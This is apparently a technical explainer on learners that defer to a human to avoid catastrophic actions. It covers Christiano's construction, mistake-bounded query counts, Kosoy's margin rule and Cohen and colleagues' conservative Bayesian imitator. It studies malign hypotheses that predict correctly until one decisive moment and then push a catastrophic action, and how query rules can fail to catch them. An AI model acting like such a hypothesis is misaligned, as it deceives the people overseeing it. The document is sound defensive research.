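In these examples, nearly all the hypotheses agree and a single one dissents. Letting a large enough majority overrule the dissenter fails, as Paul Christiano explained in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His construction has N hypotheses and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. One hypothesis is true and the other N − 1 are bad. On decision k, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction and only the true one dissents. On each of the other decisions, one bad hypothesis predicts wrongly and all the rest are right. The learner does not know k in advance.

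In this version, the learner has four hypotheses and must open or shut a valve as the human would. The dissenting prediction in each column is in bold.

| Hypothesis | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **shut** | shut | open | shut |
| 2 | open | **open** | open | shut |
| 3 | open | shut | **shut** | shut |
| 4 | open | shut | open | **open** |

If hypothesis 3 is true, the majority is right on decisions 1, 2 and 4 and catastrophically wrong on decision 3. If hypothesis 2 is true, the majority is wrong on decision 2 instead. Each hypothesis disagrees with the majority on exactly one decision, and nothing in the table shows which hypothesis is true. Mathematically, this is the class of single-point functions again, with "disagrees with the majority on this decision" in place of "yes".

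The consensus rule queries on decision 1. If hypothesis 1 is false, the answer removes only that hypothesis, and the learner queries again on decision 2. This continues until decision k, where the true hypothesis, hypothesis k, dissents from all the others and the human's answer removes them together. The learner has then made k queries and needs no more. (If k = N, it needs only N − 1, because those answers have already removed every false hypothesis.) If all values of k are equally likely, the average is about N/2 queries.

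Christiano argued from symmetry that the learner had to query on all N decisions. Michael Cohen, whose paper the thread was about, replied that the situation is not quite symmetrical, since the learner rules out some hypotheses along the way, but he agreed with the conclusion. The relevant symmetry is among the hypotheses still in the version space. Suppose the learner trusts the majority on decision 3. Its observations up to that point would be the same whether hypothesis 3 or hypothesis 4 were true, so it has no grounds for treating the two cases differently. It therefore makes the same choice in both, and that choice is catastrophic in one of them.

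A learner that always trusts the majority errs on one decision in N. With a million hypotheses that error rate is very low, but it still guarantees a catastrophe over the whole series. Accepting a small risk doesn't help much either. If k is equally likely to be any of a million decisions, a learner that wants to keep the chance of catastrophe down to 1% has to be prepared to query on about 990,000 of them, although it may find the true hypothesis sooner.

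If all N hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one has prior weight w = 1/N. A learner that acts only on unanimity can then make as many as N − 1 = 1/w − 1 queries, while the halving algorithm, which follows the majority vote, makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes.

For a detailed model of a human, the difference is enormous. Christiano guessed that w would be less than 2 to the power of minus a hundred trillion, and nobody could answer the corresponding number of queries. Even the logarithm is a hundred trillion, so the learner would first have to raise the weight of the true hypothesis by taking in a great deal of ordinary information about the human. But that information cannot remove a malign hypothesis that predicts all of it correctly.

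Christiano concluded that a better bound would need to use some other feature of the hypothesis class. For example, malign hypotheses may be few compared with the weight of the true one, in which case a rule that uses the weights can keep the number of queries logarithmic for much of the learning. Cohen accepted the query count but thought it far-fetched that malign hypotheses would diverge from the others so neatly, one at a time. Neither reply changes the result for a learner that knows only that one of its N hypotheses is true.

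### How many queries one mistake can save

Learners that may make a fixed number of mistakes fall between those that are never wrong and those that always guess. Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing even one mistake reduces the worst-case number of queries from about |H| to the order of √|H|. Their learner counts how many remaining hypotheses predict each answer. If fewer than √|H| predict the less common answer, it gives the more common one. Otherwise it queries.

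With a million hypotheses, the threshold is 1,000. Before the first mistake, every query is about an input on which at least 1,000 hypotheses predict each answer. Whichever answer is correct, the learner strikes out at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 1,000 such queries. The learner makes a mistake only when it has sided with the majority against a minority of fewer than 1,000. That mistake removes the whole majority and leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. From then on the learner uses enumeration, which needs fewer than 1,000 further queries. The total is at most

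√|H| + √|H| = 2√|H|,

or 2,000 queries instead of 999,999.

A threshold that falls as the learner uses up its queries does slightly better. If the learner has q queries left, it can safely side with the majority against a minority of about q hypotheses, because enumeration could work through that minority if it turned out to be right. The first query therefore removes a little more than q hypotheses, the next a little more than q − 1, and so on. These add up to about q²/2, so the learner needs only about √(2|H|) queries, or roughly 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

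The calculation is the same as in a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it. With one egg and 100 floors, the only safe method is to try each floor from the bottom up, which may take 100 drops. With two eggs, one can skip floors until the first egg breaks and then use the second to check the floors skipped since the last safe drop, which takes at most 14 drops in total. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and permitting k mistakes corresponds to having k + 1 eggs.

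A learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) queries. For example, with two mistakes and a million hypotheses, the first threshold is 10,000. The learner makes at most 100 queries before its first mistake, and that mistake leaves fewer than 10,000 hypotheses. The one-mistake method then needs at most 2 × √10,000 = 200 more queries, for a total of at most 300.

| Permitted mistakes | Queries that suffice for a million hypotheses |
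|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Allowing the first mistake saves by far the most queries. (The last row is the halving algorithm, which never needs to query.) If a mistake is as bad as a few thousand queries, as losing a file might be when someone can restore it from a backup with some trouble, it would be foolish to insist that the learner never make one.

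These figures assume that the learner sees the correct answer in every round, whereas in KWIK it sees the answer only after a query. If the file-clearing program follows the majority of its hypotheses and deletes a file that the scientist wanted, she may not notice for months. Until then, the wrong hypotheses stay in the version space, and the same majority can cause further mistakes. The limit of one mistake holds only if someone reports the first mistake before the program can make another.

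A learner can sometimes ensure that all its mistakes are harmless. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for disjunctions, which are rules that output yes if an input has any of an unknown set of features. Suppose the question is "Must this file be kept?", and there are 40 features, any of which might be a reason to keep a file. The program records which features are known reasons, which are known to be irrelevant, and which are unsettled. It keeps a file that has a known reason and deletes one whose features are all irrelevant. Of the remaining files, it queries about those with exactly one unsettled feature and keeps those with two or more.

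The program never deletes a file that the scientist wanted, so its only mistakes are keeping files she did not need. When it makes such a mistake, all of the file's unsettled features are irrelevant. Each mistake therefore settles at least two features, while a query settles one. If the program makes m mistakes, it can make at most 40 − 2m queries, and m is at most 20. It also runs quickly, because it tracks only the 40 features and not the trillion or so disjunctions they can form.

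This works because keeping a file is always safe. In Christiano's construction, neither action is safe by default. On most decisions, the one dissenting hypothesis predicts the catastrophic action, but on decision k, all the others do. Permitting one mistake would reduce the queries there from N − 1 to zero, because the learner could follow the majority every time and be wrong only on decision k, where it would take the catastrophic action.

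## Weighing the hypotheses: when queries grow with the logarithm of prior weight

Under strict unanimity, a hypothesis with a trillionth of the posterior weight can trigger a query as easily as one with half of it. A learner can make fewer queries by ignoring dissenting hypotheses that hold almost no weight and querying only when both sides of a disagreement hold substantial weight. Each query then removes a substantial share of the remaining weight, so the number of queries grows with ln(1/w) instead of 1/w. However, the true hypothesis may be one of the low-weight hypotheses that the learner ignores.

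### A threshold on dissent

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer and each hypothesis predicts one answer with certainty. For each question, the learner adds up the posterior weight of the hypotheses that predict yes and of those that predict no. If the smaller total is below some threshold η, say 1%, the learner gives the answer with the larger total. Otherwise it queries the human.

The human's answer to a query contradicts one of the two sides, and each side holds at least η. The learner removes the contradicted side, which leaves at most 1 − η of the weight. It then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one, which multiplies each of them by at least 1/(1 − η). The true hypothesis is never removed, so every query raises its weight by at least this factor. Its weight starts at w and cannot exceed 1, so after q queries

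w · (1/(1 − η))^q ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms gives q ≤ ln(1/w) / (−ln(1 − η)). Since −ln(1 − η) is never smaller than η, a slightly weaker but simpler limit is

q ≤ ln(1/w)/η.

For w = 2^−20, or about one in a million, and η = 0.01, the threshold learner makes at most about 1,380 queries. A learner that requires strict unanimity among 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses can make 1,048,575. If w is 2^−40, the threshold learner's limit doubles to about 2,760, while the limit for unanimity rises to more than a trillion.

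However, the derivation limits only the number of queries and does not prevent errors. In Christiano's construction with a million equally weighted hypotheses, each hypothesis that disagrees alone has a weight of one in a million, far below the threshold. The learner therefore never queries, and on decision k it takes the majority's action, which is catastrophic.

The threshold rule is certain to be right only if the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of at least η. The side that includes it then holds at least η, so the learner cannot ignore that side. To guarantee this from the first round, the designer must set η no higher than w. With η = w = 2^−20, the formula ln(1/w)/η gives about 14.5 million queries, more than under strict unanimity.

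The learner can remove the extra logarithm by keeping the original prior weights, without rescaling them, and querying whenever the lighter side holds at least w. The side with the true hypothesis always holds at least w. Each query removes at least w from a total that starts at 1 and never falls below w, so the learner makes at most 1/w − 1 queries. This is the same limit as for unanimity over 1/w hypotheses, so a threshold alone does not improve on that limit if the guarantee has to hold from the start.

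The designer could instead begin with a training period in which the human answers every question. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis is its prior weight w divided by the total prior weight of the hypotheses consistent with every answer so far. It reaches the threshold η once that total falls to w/η, which a learner that knows w can check. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining weight, this takes only 14 questions for w = 2^−20 and η = 0.01.

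In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that early learning would be about this fast. He thought that if the learner first observed a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would have predicted a different paragraph.

But ordinary observations do not remove malign hypotheses. As long as the malign hypotheses all keep predicting correctly, the remaining weight cannot fall below M + w, where M is the malign mass, so the true hypothesis's posterior weight cannot exceed w/(M + w). With η = 0.01, the true hypothesis can reach the threshold only if M is at most 99 times w.

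### Why a small total loss is not enough

A logarithm of the prior weight also appears in a result about Bayesian prediction. A Bayes mixture predicts by averaging the probabilities its hypotheses assign, weighted by their posteriors. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* cites Solomonoff's theorem that the mixture's expected squared error, summed over all rounds, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The theorem requires a discrete class of hypotheses that includes the true one. A predictor that uses only the single best hypothesis at any time has an exponentially larger bound, on the order of 1/w.

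*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* shows by example that the larger limit cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The true sequence is all ones, and each false hypothesis predicts some number of ones followed by zeros forever. If there are N hypotheses with equal weight and each round refutes one false hypothesis, a predictor that follows one hypothesis at a time may make N − 1 errors in a row.

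The mixture assigns the correct outcome a probability of (N − 1)/N in the first round, (N − 2)/(N − 1) in the second, and so on down to 1/2 in the last. The product of these probabilities is 1/N, so the mixture's total log loss is ln N. For a million hypotheses, that is about 13.8, compared with up to 999,999 errors.

This result does not solve the safety problem, because the whole loss can occur in one round. In Christiano's construction with k = 1, the true hypothesis disagrees with all the others on the first decision. The mixture gives the right action a probability of 1/N and immediately incurs a loss of ln N. If it sees the answer, it predicts perfectly from then on, so it meets the logarithmic bound even though its first action almost certainly caused the catastrophe.

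### Kosoy's margin rule

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had already published work on learners that defer to an advisor, proposed a way around the 1/w cost in the same discussion. Her rule uses an estimate of M as well as one of w. She sketched it for a choice between two actions, 0 and 1, with hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty and a predictor that always outputs the action it considers likelier. She made four safety assumptions:

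1. The designer knows a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and the learner discards every lighter hypothesis at the outset.
2. The designer knows an upper bound on the malign mass.
3. Any predictor that uses a part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
4. If some behaviour is safe, it remains safe when the learner queries the human instead of making a prediction.

Let w and M stand for these two known bounds. In each round, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that predict 0 and that no answer has contradicted, and let p₁ be the same for 1. The learner does not rescale these weights after a query. It then acts as follows:

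- If p₀ > p₁ + M, or if p₁ = 0, it outputs 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + M, or if p₀ = 0, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise, it queries.

For example, suppose the file-clearing program has six hypotheses, with w = 0.05 and M = 0.10. P, Q and R are false but harmless, with prior weights of 0.46, 0.23 and 0.16. T is true, X and Y are malign, and all three have a prior weight of 0.05 each. "Yes" means the program may delete the file.

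| Round | Hypotheses that predict yes | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Correct answer | What the learner does | Weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0.05 | 0.95 | yes | keeps the file | 1.00 |
| 2 | P | 0.46 | 0.54 | no | queries, removes P | 0.54 |
| 3 | X, Y | 0.10 | 0.44 | no | keeps the file | 0.54 |
| 4 | Q | 0.23 | 0.31 | no | queries, removes Q | 0.31 |
| 5 | R | 0.16 | 0.15 | no | queries, removes R | 0.15 |
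| 6 | X, Y | 0.10 | 0.05 | no | queries, removes X and Y | 0.05 |

In round 3 the malign hypotheses predict falsely, and the others outvote them by more than M, so the program doesn't need to ask. By round 6 the harmless hypotheses that outvoted them are gone. X and Y now have more weight than T, but their lead is only 0.05, so the program queries and the answer removes both. (Strict unanimity would have needed only one query on these files, because the answer in round 1 would have removed every hypothesis except T. The margin rule improves the worst case, not every case.)

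Zhang and Chaudhuri mention an earlier algorithm, from 2004, that combines its hypotheses in a weighted vote and abstains if the total is close to zero. Kosoy's rule ties the width of the abstention zone to the malign mass, which makes it possible to prove a safety result.

### Why malign hypotheses cannot tip the vote

Cohen explained the safety argument in a reply to Kosoy. Suppose p₀ > p₁ + M. Malign hypotheses account for at most M of the weight in p₀, so the harmless hypotheses that predict 0 weigh at least p₀ − M. That is more than p₁, which is at least the weight of the harmless hypotheses that predict 1. A predictor without malign hypotheses would therefore also output 0. The same argument works with 0 and 1 exchanged.

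If p₁ = 0, every remaining hypothesis predicts 0, so removing the malign ones would not change the prediction. Whenever the learner acts, it therefore does what a predictor without malign hypotheses would have done after seeing the same answers. By assumption 3, such a predictor is safe, and assumption 4 covers the rounds in which the learner queries instead.

Assumption 3 is stronger than it may look. Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy considered assuming only that it is safe to follow any one harmless hypothesis at any time. She called this cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

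A majority vote can combine harmless hypotheses in the same dangerous way. Suppose a file exists in three copies, and three equally weighted hypotheses each predict that the scientist wants to keep only one copy, a different one in each case. For each copy, two of the three hypotheses predict that the program may delete it. If the program handles the three copies as one batch, without taking its own deletions into account, it deletes all of them. Acting on any one hypothesis would have kept a copy, and none of the hypotheses is malign. Kosoy found assumption 3 plausible but wanted a formal justification for it.

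### How many queries the rule needs

The learner queries only if p₀ and p₁ differ by at most M. Let S = p₀ + p₁ be the total remaining weight. The heavier side then weighs at most (S + M)/2. The human's answer leaves only one side standing, so the new total S′ satisfies

S′ ≤ (S + M)/2, and therefore S′ − M ≤ (S − M)/2.

So each query at least halves the amount by which the remaining weight exceeds M. This excess is less than 1 at the start, so after log₂(1/M) queries it is at most M, and the remaining weight is at most 2M.

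After that, the halving argument gives little further help, but each query still removes at least one hypothesis. Since the learner discarded every hypothesis lighter than w at the outset, at most 2M/w hypotheses can fit into the remaining weight. The total number of queries is therefore at most about

log₂(1/M) + 2M/w.

Kosoy stated the result as roughly log(1/M) + M/w, leaving out constant factors. Continuing the halving argument until the excess is below w removes the factor of 2 and gives a limit of log₂(1/w) + M/w.

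The M/w term is unavoidable for this rule. Suppose the only hypotheses left are the true one and M/w malign ones, each with weight w. If one malign hypothesis dissents, the two sides weigh w and M. The margin is M − w, which is less than M, so the learner queries and removes only that hypothesis. The margin rule is now equivalent to strict unanimity, so the learner makes M/w queries if the malign hypotheses dissent one at a time.

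The table applies Kosoy's formula to a true hypothesis with w = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

| Malign mass M | log₂(1/M) | M/w | Queries, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−41 | 41 | 0.5 | 42 |
| 2^−30 | 30 | 1,024 | 1,054 |
| 2^−20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,596 |
| any, under strict unanimity | | | up to 1,099,511,627,775 |

With M = 2^−41, the learner needs no queries to be safe. The malign hypotheses together weigh less than w, so each one does too, and the learner discards them all at the outset. It could then follow the majority.

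With M = 2^−20, the logarithm contributes 20 queries out of more than a million. Malign hypotheses are rare in this case too, with about a millionth of the prior weight, but the true hypothesis has a million times less. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/w only if M shrinks along with w. If M stays fixed while w halves, M/w doubles, and the number of queries soon roughly doubles too. Christiano and Cohen disagreed widely about how large M/w is likely to be.

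### Why the learner must not rescale the weights

The margin rule would be unsafe if the learner rescaled its weights after each answer, as a Bayesian learner normally does, because M limits only the malign share of the prior. As answers remove harmless hypotheses, the malign share of the remaining weight can grow far beyond M.

In round 6 of the example, the remaining weights are 0.05 for T and 0.10 for X and Y together. The margin of 0.05 is less than M, so the learner queries. If the weights were rescaled to sum to 1, they would be about 0.33 and 0.67. The margin would then be about 0.33, more than three times M, and the program would delete the file, which is the action the malign hypotheses support.

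With the original weights, the learner always needs a margin of M to act. As it eliminates hypotheses, the total weight shrinks, so M becomes a larger fraction of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight falls to M, the learner can act only if all the remaining hypotheses agree.

### Harmless mistakes

The margin rule does not meet the KWIK requirement that every answer be correct. In round 1 of the example, T is outvoted, so the program keeps a file that the scientist would have let it delete. A predictor without malign hypotheses would have made the same mistake. The rule guarantees only that malign hypotheses never change the learner's action.

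Sayedi and colleagues reduced the number of queries by permitting a fixed number of mistakes, whatever their cause, while Kosoy's rule permits any number of mistakes that a harmless predictor would also make. The learner can repeat the same mistake indefinitely because it sees no answer when it acts. If someone reported every mistake, each report would remove more than half of the remaining weight, so the learner could make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or 40 for w = 2^−40.

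Whether these mistakes are harmless depends on assumption 3. In the first file-clearing example, the crude hypothesis D, which would have had the program delete the raw measurements, had a prior weight of 0.4. If D had started with 0.6 and M had been 0.1, D's weight would have exceeded the combined weight of the others by 0.2, which is more than M, and the program would have deleted the measurements without asking, whereas the consensus rule would have queried the human.

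The margin rule gives up some protection against crude hypotheses in return for fewer queries. This is a reasonable trade if crude hypotheses rarely make catastrophic errors, or if enough ordinary training has removed most of them before the learner faces high stakes. The rule provides no way to check either condition.

### Estimating w and M

Kosoy acknowledged that the two bounds would not be easy to determine, though she expected any alignment protocol to need parameters of this kind. Overestimating w may cause the learner to discard the true hypothesis before the first round, and underestimating M may allow malign hypotheses to win a vote by more than the required margin.

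Errors in the cautious direction only add queries, but they can add many. When w = 2^−40 and M = 2^−30, the learner needs about 1,050 queries. If the designer sets w a thousand times too low and M a thousand times too high, M/w becomes a million times larger, and the limit rises to about a billion queries. A designer with only a vague idea of w and M may therefore have to choose between a guarantee that is useless in practice and one that may not hold.

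The margin rule also requires more computation, because the learner has to know what every remaining hypothesis predicts in order to add up the weights. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time, much as a search for a good neural network ends with one network. He estimated that the margin rule would need about M/w times as much computation to make predictions as such an algorithm. Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, although she could only speculate about neural networks.

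### What changes when the human's answers vary

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's rule settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and a human whose answers do not vary. Kosoy was fairly sure that removing the simplifying assumptions would mostly add technical complications. For a human whose answers vary, Christiano guessed that the number of queries would grow as (M/w)², because malign hypotheses could act through small shifts in probability instead of plainly false predictions.

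He did not derive the square, but the coin-learning example suggests where it might come from. It takes on the order of 1/s² observations to tell apart two probabilities that differ by s. If malign hypotheses could do harm by shifting probabilities by as little as w/M, detecting them would take on the order of (M/w)² queries. For w = 2^−40 and M = 2^−30, that would be about a million queries instead of about a thousand. For M = 2^−20, it would be about a trillion, as many as strict unanimity can need when answers do not vary.

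Cohen was less confident that the argument would carry over. If each prediction is either right or wrong, a learner whose errors tend to zero must eventually stop making them, so their total is finite. But errors in probabilities can shrink toward zero while their sum grows without limit. For example, if a malign hypothesis shifts the probability of some action by 1/t in round t, the shifts add up to about 14 over the first million rounds, so on average they would change the learner's action about 14 times. Cohen wasn't sure that this would cause trouble for Kosoy's rule, and the bounds that he and his coauthors proved for a human whose answers vary use a different rule.

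## A human whose answers vary: the conservative Bayesian imitator

Suppose a sales representative offers a discount to about half of the clients who ask for one, deciding by intuition. One hypothesis gives her a 50% chance of offering it, and another gives her 70%. Neither a discount nor a refusal contradicts either hypothesis, so a learner that discards only contradicted hypotheses keeps both forever. If it also queries her whenever the hypotheses assign different probabilities, it queries her about every client.

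Her decisions do shift the posterior weights. Each discount multiplies the weight of the 70% hypothesis, relative to the true one, by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.6. After 100 decisions, half of them discounts, the false hypothesis's relative weight falls to about a six-thousandth of its original value, but it never reaches zero. It can also rise for a while, since ten discounts in a row would multiply it by 29. So the learner needs a rule for ignoring hypotheses with little weight, and any such rule carries some risk of ignoring the true one.

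Cohen and colleagues built an imitator for a human whose answers vary, and proved limits on both its risk and the number of queries it makes. The imitator acts in the human's place, in an environment that never restarts. The proofs assume realizability and allow infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be listed in order.

### One round of the imitator

The designer sets a threshold α between 0 and 1. In each round, the imitator does the following:

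1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It forms the top set. The hypothesis in nth place belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n hypotheses.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to the human's taking that action. It takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator queries. The human then chooses the action, and the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to her choice and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

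The weights change only after a query, because an action that the imitator chose for itself is no evidence about the human.

In the example below, α is 0.05 and G is the true hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of the weight down to its rank | In the top set? | Discount | Full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.60 | 0.60/0.60 = 1 | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| G (true) | 0.39 | 0.39/0.99 ≈ 0.39 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
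| J | 0.01 | 0.01/1.00 = 0.01 | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Minimum over F and G | | | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The imitator offers the discount with probability 0.5, quotes the full price with probability 0.3, and queries the human with the remaining probability, θ = 0.2. Although F and G disagree, the imitator acts 80% of the time because both hypotheses give the discount a probability of at least 0.5 and the full price at least 0.3. With α = 0.01, J would join the top set, which would lower the minimum probability for the discount to 0.1 and raise θ to 0.6.

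As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the minimum probability for an action cannot exceed the human's probability of taking it. If she would never take an action, the imitator never takes it either, however much weight the other hypotheses have.

### Why the true hypothesis stays in the top set

By Theorem 2, the true hypothesis remains in the top set in every round with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousand times smaller than w, the probability that it ever drops out is at most 0.1%.

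The proof follows one number, the inverse z of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. If the imitator doesn't query, z stays the same. Suppose it does query. Let wᵢ be the current weight of hypothesis i and pᵢ(a) the probability it gives to action a, let v be the current weight of the true hypothesis, and let d(a) be the human's actual probability of taking a. If she takes action a, Bayes' rule makes the new value of z

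Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(a) / (v·d(a)).

She takes a with probability d(a), so to find the expected new value we multiply by d(a) and add over the actions. The two factors d(a) cancel, which leaves

(1/v)·Σₐ Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(a) ≤ 1/v.

The double sum is at most 1, because the weights sum to 1 and each hypothesis's probabilities sum to 1, so z does not rise on average. The double sum is less than 1 if some hypotheses assign probability to actions the human never takes, since those actions drop out of the sum.

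In the table, z for G is 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If the representative offers the discount, G's weight falls to about 0.317 and z rises to 3.16. If she quotes the full price, G's weight rises to about 0.508 and z falls to 1.97. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average z is still 2.56.

Suppose we stop at the first round in which z reaches 1/α. Because z never rises on average, its expected value when we stop is at most its starting value, 1/w. If p is the probability that z ever reaches 1/α, then p·(1/α) ≤ 1/w, so p ≤ α/w. As long as z stays below 1/α, the true hypothesis has a weight above α. The combined weight of any group of hypotheses is at most 1, so the true one then passes the test for the top set, which completes the proof.

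The argument doesn't depend on what the false hypotheses are like. A malign hypothesis can lower the true one's posterior weight only if the human happens to take actions to which the malign hypothesis assigned higher probability than the true one did, and no choice of predictions can make that happen more often than chance allows.

### How often the imitator queries

Theorem 1 limits the queries. If there are K possible actions and θₜ is the query probability in round t, then

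E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ C, where C = K·(24/w + 12)/α³.

A finite sum of cubes forces the query probability toward zero, but it doesn't make the number of queries finite. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and about 20,000 in the first hundred million, and the total would grow without limit. In general, the expected number of queries in t rounds is at most C^(1/3)·t^(2/3), because the average of the θₜ cannot exceed the cube root of the average of their cubes. The expected share of rounds with a query is therefore at most (C/t)^(1/3), which is below 1 once t exceeds C and shrinks as t grows.

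As long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the learner is still protected against a malign hypothesis that predicts correctly until queries become rare. Cohen explained in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the query probability θ rises in the same round in which the two hypotheses diverge.

The constant C is much larger than the 1/w of strict unanimity. Theorem 2 is useful only if α is smaller than w, so 1/α³ is larger than 1/w³. Together with the factor 24/w, this makes C grow as 1/w⁴. Suppose w = 2^−20, about one in a million, and α is a hundredth of w. With two actions, C is about 6 × 10^31. Halving both w and α makes C 16 times larger. Cohen and his coauthors called this dependence a weakness and did not know whether a better proof could remove it.

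### Where the powers come from

The proof starts with a simpler problem, in which a learner predicts a sequence and sees every outcome. Theorem 6 applies the imitator's rule to this problem, taking the minimum probability over the top set for each possible outcome. It shows that the expected sum of the squared leftover probabilities over all rounds is at most C, where K is now the number of possible outcomes.

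The first step is to average the predictions of the n hypotheses with the most posterior weight, in proportion to their weights. Cohen and colleagues show that for any n, the squared errors of this average add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation.

A full Bayes mixture would have a total of only ln(1/w). The average over n hypotheses does worse because its members change. Each hypothesis's score is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the sequence so far. Different sets of n hypotheses may score best after different next outcomes, so the sums of the n best scores for all possible next outcomes can add up to more than the current sum. This excess is a source of error. However, the sum of the n best scores is always at least w times the true probability of the sequence, and these sums add up to at most 1 over all sequences of a given length. These two facts limit the expected relative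 excess, summed over all rounds, to 1/w.

The second step isolates one hypothesis. The average over the first n and the average over the first n − 1 differ only by the hypothesis in nth place. If that hypothesis makes up at least a share α of the first n, one can recover its prediction from the two averages, and this magnifies their errors by at most 1/α. Squaring turns this into 1/α², with an extra factor of 2. The top set has at most 1/α members, since a hypothesis in nth place can have at most a share 1/n. Adding up their errors gives

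(2/α²) · (1/α) · 2(6/w + 3) = (24/w + 12)/α³.

Going from the error in each outcome's probability to the total leftover probability brings in the factor K.

Unlike the sequence predictor, the imitator learns about the human only when it queries, which it does with probability θ. A disagreement of size θ therefore adds θ² to the total only a fraction θ of the time, or θ³ on average, so the limit applies to the sum of the cubes.

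### How closely the imitator follows the human

The other three theorems apply if the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Theorem 3 concerns the actions the imitator chooses for itself. The imitator gives each action at most the probability the human does, so the shortfalls add up to exactly θ. In the table they are 0 for the discount and 0.2 for the full price. The cubes of θ have a finite sum, so the cubes of the total difference between imitator and human do too, and the expected sum is at most C/(1 − α/w).

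Theorem 4 looks at whole histories instead of single actions. Suppose someone reads a record of t rounds that does not show who chose each action, and has to judge whether the imitator or the human was in charge. The KL divergence is the expected strength of the evidence that the imitator was, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. It is at most

C^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

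The evidence can accumulate without end, but the amount added per round tends to zero. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the environment and the human react only to what the imitator does, not to who chose each action.

Theorem 5 is the result about disasters. Let P be the probability that some event happens within t rounds if the human acts throughout, and let P′ be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge while the true hypothesis stays in the top set. With R = C·t² and x = R/(27P), the theorem states that

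P′ ≤ R / (ln x − 3·ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

The proof uses the fact that in each round, the probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the human in charge. (In the table, the discount has probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 1.2 times the human's 0.5.) These factors multiply over many rounds, and Theorem 1 limits their product on average. But an unlikely event might happen mainly in histories with unusually many queries, and allowing for this weakens the result considerably. As P goes to zero, the result guarantees only that P′ shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of ln(1/P).

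The inequality behind the formula can limit P′ to less than 1 only if P is below exp(−R^(1/3)). Even if C and t were both only 1,000, P would have to be below e^(−1000). The theorem therefore gives no usable limit for an event that a careful human would cause once in a million years. By far the strongest practical guarantee in the paper covers events that the human would never cause. Zero multiplied by 1 + θ is still zero, so the imitator can cause such an event only if the true hypothesis leaves the top set, and the probability of that is at most α/w.

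### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small invented problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes/no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and photogenic food. For each client, she answers "yes" to each choice with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hypothesis specifies all twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses, one of which is true.

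In each round, the first client needs a restaurant with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise there is nothing to do, and all the hypotheses predict this. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single restaurant without one.

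In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, with α = 10^−14, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries (±53) per run, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant in about 12,300 rounds of each run, so the agent had to choose in about 4% of those.

One round shows how cautious the imitator is. By round 1,000 of one run, a single hypothesis had about 80% of the posterior weight, and it assigned a probability of 0.222 to a certain combination of choices for the second client. The imitator instead used 0.111, the probability assigned by another hypothesis that had only about a four-millionth as much weight but was still in the top set.

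Theorem 1's limit for this experiment is easy to calculate. There are 17 actions (16 combinations and doing nothing), and if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, 24/w + 12 is about 12.75 million. Multiplying these by 1/α³ = 10^42 gives

C ≈ 17 × 12,750,000 × 10^42 ≈ 2 × 10^50.

But each cube is at most 1, so the sum of the cubes over 32,768 rounds cannot exceed 32,768. The theorem could rule something out only after about 2 × 10^50 rounds. The bound therefore gives no information about the number of queries in this experiment, and the imitator did far better than anyone has proved it must.

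Theorem 2, by contrast, limits the risk of ever losing the true hypothesis to α/w, which is about 5 in a billion here. Even with a much larger α of 10^−8, the risk would be at most about 0.5%.

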